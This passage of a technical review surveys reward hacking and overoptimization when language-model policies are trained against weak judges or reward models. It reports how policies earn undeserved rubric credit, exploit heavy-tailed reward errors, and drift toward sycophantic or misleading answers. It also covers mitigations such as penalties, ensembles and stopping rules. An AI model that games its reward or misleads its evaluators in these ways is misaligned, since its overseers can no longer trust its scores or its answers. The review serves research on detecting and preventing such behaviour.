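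Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no such effect of size. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. A judge model checked every item, and the reward was the share of items it credited, weighted by importance. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini. The true reward came from three of the strongest models available, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which checked the same items.

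Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items for which the policy had just started to receive credit and measured exploitation as the share that all three reference models rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% for a 7B policy. For the 14B and 32B policies, it also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies were not much better at finding undeserved credit, although the harm could still differ if one policy gained more new credits than another.

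In about a third of the cases of undeserved credit, the item had two requirements and the answer met only one. In others, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, or gave credit to an answer that was merely on the right topic. The mix of errors changed little during training or with a stronger judge, which made about a seventh as many. So the policies seem to have led the judge to make more of the same errors rather than new kinds.

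Neither study settles what would happen with a much more capable policy. Raychev and colleagues turned off their policies' reasoning mode, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 2024. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o-mini was weaker than all of these policies, because OpenAI has not published its size. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers the hypothesis that exploitation gets worse as models become more capable, because every judge compresses many aspects of quality into one score and a stronger policy searches harder for what the score leaves out. Measurements so far support this only weakly for language models judged by a fixed reward model.

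### Accurate judges that teach badly

Raychev and colleagues' study also shows that the more accurate of two judges can produce the worse policy. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did on pairs of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the answer-only judge reached the higher peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, and the uncertainty range excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons.

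In one run, a 4B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge reached its best gold rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460, the judge's rating of the policy had risen by 163 points, but the gold rating had fallen to 501. On the Elo scale, that drop means the gold model would prefer the earlier version in about 85% of comparisons. Training the judge for longer raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later checkpoint trained a worse policy.

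The comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the reasoning and answer-only judges were also trained differently. The gold model gave answer-only verdicts too, so it may share some biases with the answer-only judges. When a much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from policies trained with answer-only judges in just 42 of 80 cases.

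Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Suppose one reward model scores the right answer to the PIN question 2.01 and the wrong one 2.00, while another scores them 3 and 1. Both rank the pair correctly, but the first gives ordinary reinforcement learning a very weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that accuracy combined with the spread of scores over the starting policy's answers predicted gains in true reward better than either did alone. Training on a proxy could even raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, at least for the first few passes through the data, but the gains from the proxy stopped sooner and sometimes reversed. A weak judge may therefore be useful early in training but become harmful if training continues for long.

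### Fresh labels and several reward models

More preference data makes a proxy harder to exploit. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data brought higher gold rewards. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons changed nothing, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that research on overoptimization has often taken the proxy as given without examining how far its preference data allows a policy to move.

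It should help even more to collect labels on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the gold reward rises by

b · d · log k

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add 1.9 to the original 1.36. That is almost certainly an overestimate, because the formula's slope is infinite at the starting model, which overvalues short rounds. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, and they note that the formula probably fails near the starting model.

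*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. The most reliable procedure was to pool the comparisons from every round and restart the policy from the supervised model each time. Restarting discards any undesirable behavior the policy has learned, but requires repeating its training.

Labeling new answers can correct a reward model's mistakes only if the labels come from a source more accurate than the current model, and in weak supervision there may be no such source. Raychev and colleagues' judges labeled new stories at every step, but the judges never changed, so they could repeat the same mistakes.

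Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores by averaging them or taking the lowest. An answer then gets an inflated score only if most or all of the models overrate it. In the iterated experiments, the ways of combining scores performed about equally well, so the paper recommends the one that needs the least computation. Combinations gained the most from the step up to 160 million parameters. They use more memory and time than a single reward model, and they can't correct an error that all the reward models learned from the same judge.

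### Penalties, updated reward models and stopping rules

Developers commonly use a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point but not how good it was at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

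A strong penalty can also prevent useful changes. With an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues tried DPO penalties from β = 0.1 down to β = 0.002. The best gold rating was about 380 with the strongest penalty and 1,122 with the weakest. The runs were fairly short, so the decline under weak penalties may not have begun.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model during training without new labels. The reward model takes the policy's hidden states as input, along with its answers. After each step, the method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt as a preference pair and retrains a small part of the reward model on it. Compared with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm using a fixed reward model, this raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for length.

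The gains suggest that the reward model stays more accurate as the policy changes, but the new pairs contain no outside information. If the reward model scores the wrong PIN answer highest and the right one lowest, the update marks the wrong answer as preferred and strengthens the mistake. This method should work best when the reward model is mostly right but out of date, which may not be true of a weak judge.

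Using a stronger judge made the largest difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the reference models on 83% of medical items, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. With the strong judge, between 15% and 21% of new credits on medical questions were undeserved, and the share didn't grow during training. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Similarly, Raychev and colleagues' best 4B policy trained with a 14B answer-only judge, the largest they tested. However, a stronger judge isn't available in the weak-supervision setting.

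Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that uses only the policy. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as training teaches the policy what the rubric requires. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the reference models' scores peaked, although the judge's own scores kept rising until about the end. The method presumably depends on the policy understanding the rubric better than the judge does, which is plausible when the policy is the stronger model.

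Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Their detectors worked well in some simulations, but each performed close to chance in at least one.

### Errors the gold model cannot reveal

In all the gold-model experiments, "true reward" means the score of another model, which Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation. Their curves show the effects of a proxy departing from its labels, but they miss any difference between those labels and what people want. If the gold model overrates confident answers, the proxies learn to do so as well, and the resulting overconfidence raises the measured "true reward". Flaws of this kind include rewarding flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, and rewarding answers that mislead human evaluators. The gold labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas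 people often disagree when two answers are close in quality. For both reasons, overoptimization could begin earlier in practice than the curves suggest.

Raychev and colleagues' gold model may have overrated their policies' stories. It had learned from human-written stories, on which it agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time, but nobody tested whether it could still recognize good writing after a policy had trained for hundreds of steps. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. Readers who saw more than one of these stories would surely object to the repetition, but the gold model compared stories one pair at a time and rated the checkpoint highly.

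Mahmoud and colleagues checked their true reward for the medical policy trained with the strong judge by having the same three reference models compare answers without the rubric. The reference models preferred the trained policy to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less accurate. The judge applied the rubrics fairly well, but about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding.

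A gold model is still useful for comparing training methods, as long as its errors differ from the judge's. A closer test of weak supervision would keep Gao and colleagues' design but use a small model to label the proxies' training data and the gold model only to score the results. The proxies would then learn the weak judge's consistent mistakes in addition to making their own, and training policies of several sizes could show whether stronger policies exploit those mistakes sooner.

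## Mathematical analyses of weak preference signals

In the gold-model experiments, optimizing a flawed reward usually helped at first and sometimes did harm later. Researchers have used mathematical analysis to try to work out when each happens. Their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the judge's errors.

### A judge with independent errors

A simple model from the previous section treats a judge's score U for an answer as the answer's true quality V plus an unrelated error X. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses this model to study what happens when people maximize an approximate measure of a goal. If V and X are both normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an answer with score u is

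u · var(V) / [var(V) + var(X)]

where var is the variance. A noisier judge makes this fraction smaller but can't make it negative, so a higher score always means higher expected quality.

For example, suppose answer quality has a variance of 1. A judge whose errors also have a variance of 1 picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, and its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. If the errors have a variance of 4, these figures fall to 65% and 0.45. Best-of-16 sampling raises average quality by 1.25 standard deviations with the first judge and 0.79 with the second. The second judge needs more than 200 samples to match the first judge's gain. In this model, selecting with a weak judge never lowers average quality, but it takes more samples to reach a given improvement. Averaging the scores of several independent judges reduces the number of samples needed.

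Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). A perfect judge would contribute only the first factor, so at the same β the policy's average quality is as high as if it had trained on the true reward. The second factor moves the policy toward answers that the judge overrates, which doesn't lower average quality here but adds to the KL divergence. With normal distributions, average quality rises by √(2 · KL) standard deviations times the correlation between score and quality. At a KL divergence of 4.5, that is 2.1 standard deviations for the first judge and 1.3 for the second.

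This gain never turns into a loss, so at least one of the mathematical model's assumptions must be false for the language models whose quality fell in the previous section.

### Errors that depend on quality

If the errors are related to quality but everything is still normally distributed, the fraction above becomes [var(V) + cov(V, X)] / var(U), where cov is the covariance. Any judge that beats chance still helps, because the fraction is negative only if the judge overrates bad answers so strongly that it picks the worse answer more than half the time, as Li and colleagues' supervisor did on harmlessness comparisons.

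A judge that beats chance can still mislead when the distributions are not all normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a judge that scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large errors on mediocre ones. Quality has a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality.

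Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32. Excellent answers are so rare that almost every answer above 4 is a mediocre one with a lucky error. As the threshold keeps rising, average quality approaches 1, not zero as the paper says, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck. With independent errors, it would grow without limit.

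*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which a judge's large errors tend to occur on low-quality answers. In this case, quality falls toward zero faster when extreme errors are rarer, so a judge without extreme errors isn't necessarily safer.

The toy model also assumes that the judge's errors follow the same pattern throughout training. Gao and colleagues suspected that the errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the judge learned from. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, because optimization amplifies those errors.

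### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value increases. Financial returns are a common example. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed over the starting model's answers, a KL penalty can't limit the reward, because some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. These policies behave like the starting model almost all the time and very occasionally write an answer with an enormous reward.

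The table gives an invented example. With probability 10/t, the new policy writes an answer that scores above a threshold t, and otherwise it behaves like the starting model. The starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New policy's share of answers above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
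|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed row and by about 10 in every light-tailed row. The KL divergence is roughly the new share of high-scoring answers times the logarithm of the factor by which that share has grown. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows slowly while the share shrinks quickly, so the KL divergence approaches zero. With a light tail, the two changes cancel and the KL divergence stays roughly constant.

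If the extreme scores come from the judge's errors and true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here "catastrophic" means the whole gain is lost, though quality need not fall below its starting level.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still improve quality. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare overrated answers more extreme than by keeping the rest good. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this, but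 can distort the goal if extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades stocks.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling overrated. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, too little for the exploit to be useful.

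These tests support the light-tail assumption only for answers that the starting model might plausibly write. Best-of-16,000 sampling has a KL divergence of about 9, and reinforcement learning can exceed that. The tests also measured the whole reward instead of its errors, and neither reward model learned from a deliberately weak judge.

Even for ordinary reward models, it looks doubtful that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall instead. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out that the errors of those reward models had heavier tails.

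Penalizing Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence can more strongly discourage rare, extreme answers. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few answers that have become a million times more likely dominate it. In the heavy-tailed rows of the table, the Rényi divergence rises from 9.2 to 13.8 while the KL divergence falls toward zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward for a broad family of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, a Rényi penalty kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. The proof doesn't guarantee that true quality improves.

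### A penalty based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee about true quality without assuming independent errors or normal distributions. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a known positive correlation r under the starting policy. Average speed in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation is such a proxy. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes among normal human drivers, and the correlation breaks down only when the trained cars block the ramp.

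To see how the guarantee works, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy. The proxy reward then splits into two parts:

proxy = r · true + √(1 − r²) · Z

Z also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. In the worst case, training raises Z as much as it can. The limit on that rise depends on the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's answers, minus one. A policy can raise the average of Z by at most √χ², so

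rise in true reward ≥ [rise in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

The 65% judge from the toy model has r = 0.45. If the proxy reward rises by 1 standard deviation at χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.24. If the same rise occurs at χ² = 2, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

For language models, the bound quickly stops guaranteeing improvement. χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1, so a KL divergence of 5 means χ² is at least 147. With the same judge, the proxy reward would have to rise by almost 11 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement, but in the toy model it would rise by only about 3. The theory gives a reason to penalize χ² instead of KL divergence, but it rarely proves that a trained policy is better than its starting point.

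Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave a score of 16.81, and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27), though the χ² runs varied less (0.07).

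The experiment confirmed that the two rewards were correlated under the starting policy. But the recommended penalty strength depends on r, which can only be measured with true rewards. Developers with only a weak judge would have to guess r.

For agents that take many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on which probabilities it compares. In the blood sugar simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can look almost identical to the starting policy but still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in how often each state and action occurs. This raised the true reward from −72.6 to −47.6 (in thousands), while a KL penalty on the actions alone gave −73.4. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

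### Why accuracy does not predict how fast a policy learns

These results concern where optimization leads, but a reward model also affects how quickly the policy gets there. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyzes policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. Suppose a policy can write two answers, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and a single parameter controls the log-odds of A. The gradient of the average reward is

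p(1 − p) · (score of A − score of B)

The previous section compared two reward models that both rank the PIN answers correctly. If the policy writes the right answer 60% of the time, the model that scores the right answer 3 and the wrong answer 1 gives a gradient of 0.48, while the model that scores them 2.01 and 2.00 gives a gradient of 0.0024.

With many possible answers, the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to write limits how fast training can raise the reward. The paper proves that the time needed to raise any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Scaling up every score by a constant increases the variance but also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it didn't change the results in preliminary experiments.

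Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives almost equal scores to all the likely answers. It can be fast even when the model ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as one good answer scores much higher than everything else. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it.

The researchers tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the true reward. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because they had built one reward model to be perfectly accurate but have low variance. There were also too few reward models for a precise estimate.

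The choice of test answers also affected which reward model looked best. One trained only on existing UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76.2% of such pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, ranked 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly, and the scores it gave to answers had twice the variance. The first would look better on a standard accuracy test, but the researchers found that reward models like it worked poorly for training policies.

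The best reward model also depends on the policy. If a reward model's scores differ only on answers that a policy never writes, that policy learns nothing from it. The researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and different reward models worked best for different policies. This could be a particular problem for weak judges, because as a policy improves, its answers may differ mainly in ways that a weak judge can't detect. The scores would then become nearly equal, and learning would slow down. Nobody has tested this directly with a deliberately weak judge.

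The minimum-time result covers ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. The proofs that an inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster, and that the best reward model depends on the policy, also assume that each answer has its own adjustable parameter. Real models share parameters across answers, so training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. The experiments used ordinary models and estimated gradients, and still showed the predicted pattern.

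### Errors that help and errors that don't matter

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, from the same research group, study which errors slow training down. In their simplest case, training changes an answer's log-odds at a rate of

answer's current probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

A common answer can therefore crowd out a better but rare one. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.6 half the time, an excellent answer worth 1 in 1% of cases, and a useless answer worth 0 otherwise. Its average reward is 0.31. The mediocre answer gains probability at a rate of 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 and the excellent one at a rate of 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007, so training mostly reinforces the mediocre answer. If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01 and the mediocre answer loses probability. This mistake speeds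 up learning because the excellent answer now gains probability at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

Other errors are usually harmless, such as scoring a bad answer slightly too low or giving a wrong score to an answer that the policy almost never writes. Shang and colleagues prove the second claim under the assumption that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, which rules out the enormous scores that let very rare answers do so much damage in the heavy-tail result. Their proof also requires the answer to be rarer the longer training lasts, so it provides little assurance for long runs.

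The proofs apply to a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. For language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These were usually better than plain accuracy at predicting a policy's performance after training, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### A bias-variance analysis of weak-to-strong training

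Most of these results describe a policy and a flawed reward, wherever the flaws come from. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, analyze a strong model trained on a weak model's labels. They define each model's risk as the average squared difference between its reward and the true reward, and the misfit as the average squared difference between the two models' rewards. They prove that

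strong model's risk ≤ (√weak model's risk + √misfit)²

This is the triangle inequality. If the weak model is typically 0.3 away from the truth and the strong model is typically 0.1 away from the weak one, the strong model is at most 0.4 away from the truth. The bound holds for any distribution of errors, but it can never show that the strong model has improved on the weak one, because it is always at least as large as the weak model's risk. It also gets looser as the models disagree more, even though the strong model has to disagree with the weak one to surpass it.

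An exact equation in the proof is more informative:

strong model's risk = weak model's risk − misfit − 2ε

Here ε is the average of (true reward − strong reward) × (strong reward − weak reward). It is positive if the strong model tends to move from the weak reward toward the true one, but not far enough. If ε is zero, the risk falls by the full misfit, from 0.09 to 0.08 in the example. If ε is negative enough, the strong model is worse than its supervisor. Calculating ε requires the true reward, so we can use the equation to explain results in staged experiments, but not to predict them in practice.

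Osooli and colleagues split the weak model's risk and the misfit into bias, variance and covariance. The weak model's risk, for example, is

bias² + variance of the weak reward + variance of the true reward − 2 × covariance of the two

They then tested which of these quantities predicted failure. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was the weak model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the strong one. The weak model learned from human preferences, either by fine-tuning on the preferred answers or through RLHF, then labeled new pairs. The strong model learned from those labels, again by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Combining these training choices with two datasets of harmlessness comparisons gave eight settings.

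The failure measure, "blind-spot deception", is the share of the strong model's errors in which it gives the correct answer a probability below 25% while the weak model's probability is between 25% and 75%. Like Yang and colleagues' measure, it shows where confident errors occur but doesn't test for intent to deceive. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%.

The variance of the strong model's reward was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings, compared with 0.83 for the risk bound and 0.60 for the covariance between the two models. Without the most extreme setting, the correlation for variance was still 0.89. On HH-RLHF, however, when the strong model used reinforcement learning, the share was lower with an RLHF-trained weak model (7.3%) than with a fine-tuned one (16.2%), even though the variance was higher with the RLHF-trained model.

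There are stronger reasons for doubt than the small number of settings. The strong models ranked between 44% and 53% of the 5,000 test pairs correctly, about as good as guessing, so the results may not apply to weak-to-strong training that works. The paper also used confidence scores as rewards, and its "true reward" was the weak model's own confidence on pairs labeled by people, so the calculated bound doesn't limit the strong model's real error. In the most extreme setting, the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.117 for the strong model's confidence, but the number of confident errors it reports implies at least 0.16, so one of the two reported figures is probably wrong.

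## Reward models compared with the people who labeled their data

Whether a judge's errors are random or follow a pattern also determines whether a reward model can become a better judge than the people whose choices it learned from. To tell whether it has, researchers need a standard other than the training labels. They have used four:

- Single labelers: how often the model picks the same answer as one person. This is the cheapest measure, but it counts the person's mistakes against the model.
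- Pooled labels: how often the model agrees with the majority of several people. Pooling removes some of their random errors.
- Experts: how often the model agrees with people who have more skill or more time. Experts also make mistakes, and ordinary labelers may share some of them.
- Checkable answers: how often the model prefers an answer that a calculation or a test shows to be right. Only some tasks have such answers.

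### How a model can surpass its labelers

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, that each labeler picks it 75% of the time, and that the labelers' mistakes are independent. Two labelers are then both right on 56.25% of pairs and both wrong on 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%. A majority vote of three labelers is right on 84%.

A reward model can do better than this even with only one label per pair, because it learns from what many pairs have in common. Suppose 1,000 of the pairs resemble the PIN question, with one answer that counts correctly and one that wrongly rules out a leading zero, and about 750 of the labels favor the correct answer. The loss is lowest when the model gives the correct answer a 75% chance of winning, which is a lead of 1.1 points. Any positive lead ranks the pair correctly, so the model gets all 1,000 right although a quarter of its labels were wrong. With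 only 25 such pairs, the wrong answer would get more labels than the correct one only 0.3% of the time. The model does have to detect that the pairs are alike and not simply memorize each label.

On a test that uses one person's labels, this perfect model would score only 75%. In general, if the model is right on a share a of pairs and a labeler on a share q, they agree on

a · q + (1 − a)(1 − q)

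This is the same arithmetic used to show why uniform label noise leaves PGR unchanged. Two labelers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², the formula's value when a = q. So if errors are independent, a model that agrees with labelers more often than they agree with each other is more accurate than they are.

### Errors that labelers share

Now suppose that on 15% of pairs every labeler prefers the worse answer, perhaps because it is longer and looks more careful. On the other pairs, each labeler makes independent mistakes about 12% of the time, and so is still right on 75% of pairs overall. The table compares the two cases for a reward model trained on unlimited labels.

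| | All errors independent | Errors shared on 15% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler is right | 75% | 75% |
| Two labelers agree | 62.5% | 82% |
| Majority of three is right | 84% | 82% |
| Reward model is right | 100% | 85% |
| Reward model agrees with one labeler | 75% | 90% |

When labelers share errors, the reward model looks much better on the usual test but is worse. It still surpasses a single labeler because it has filtered out the independent mistakes, but more labels from the same kind of people will not correct the other 15%. Finding those errors would require an expert without the bias or a checkable answer.

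A reward model can be worse than its labelers on some pairs. If each labeler has a 60% chance of preferring the worse answer on a certain kind of pair, each is right 40% of the time, but a model that learns the majority's choice is never right on those pairs. Something like this probably happened with Li and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons, where the student scored below a supervisor that was worse than chance.

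### Agreement rates in OpenAI's early studies

Some of the most detailed agreement data come from GPT-3-era models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers served as the experts in this study because they defined a good summary by their own judgment, trained the labelers to match it, and dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

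The table shows how often different judges agreed. In each row, the same model wrote both summaries in every pair, which makes the choices hard. The last row covers news summaries, and the reward model had not trained on any comparisons of those.

| Summaries compared | Two labelers | A labeler and a pool of labelers | A labeler and the 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B model before reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
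| Reddit, 6.7B model before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Reddit, 6.7B model after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| News articles | 66.9% | 74.5% | 66.5% |

The reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did, slightly better in two rows and slightly worse in the other two. Pools of labelers did better in all four. This suggests that the reward model was about as accurate as one labeler. For the summaries in the first row, the researchers also agreed with the reward model about as often as with a single labeler (78.0% and 77.7% of pairs), and more often with a pool (84.4%). These figures have standard errors of two to four points, so a small difference between the model and a single labeler could have gone unnoticed.

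Much of the disagreement looks like random error. In the reward model's training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. In the part of the data with enough shared comparisons to pool labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three labelers 77% of the time, close to the 78% that the formula above predicts if everyone's errors are independent. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still better to keep. Both results make sense if many of the errors cancel out.

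Agreement rates can't reveal a mistake that labelers and researchers share, because it produces no disagreement. The researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs when they worked alone and on about 95% when they discussed the pairs first. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also spread one person's mistake to everyone else.

Test pairs with a known better answer can reveal more. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people and the reward model to choose between the versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7B reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version 66.0% of the time and people 76.2%. The reward model evidently favored length more than people did. It also preferred a post's title to the same title printed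 twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the 1.3B reward model.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) repeated part of this work with the same comparisons. Its 1.3B reward model agreed with labelers on 64.8% of pairs, within the 57.4% to 67.5% range that Stiennon and colleagues found for a model of that size across different kinds of summaries.

A reward model might also learn the habits of the particular people who labeled its data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested this while developing InstructGPT. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labelers who had labeled the training data and 69.6% on the others. The models lost 2.8 points, about an eighth of their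 advantage over guessing, so most of what they had learned applied to other labelers too.

This result suggests that labelers' personal habits explain only a limited part of what a reward model learns. It is weaker evidence about habits that a whole workforce shares, because all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also hired new labelers without a screening test, who agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. The new labelers may have judged better, made more of the same mistakes or seen easier pairs.

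Labels can differ from what developers want because of the instructions labelers receive. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness while collecting training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. A reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly would still have fallen short of the evaluation standard.

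### Answers that agree with the user

Labelers may share the error of preferring sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features alone.

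The model correctly predicted which answer people preferred in 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of people's preferences, although being truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

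A six-point difference can matter because training can magnify a small, consistent preference. Suppose that two answers are otherwise equal, people choose the flattering one 56% of the time, and a reward model learns this preference exactly. With β = 0.1, as in the PIN example, a policy that initially wrote each answer half the time would write the flattering one 92% of the time after training.

Sharma and colleagues also optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As they optimized harder, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then added a conversation to the reward model's prompt in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling gave more truthful answers with this prompt than without it. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful answers better than its normal scores suggested. It may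 have been able to judge better than its labelers, but it was trained to predict their choices.

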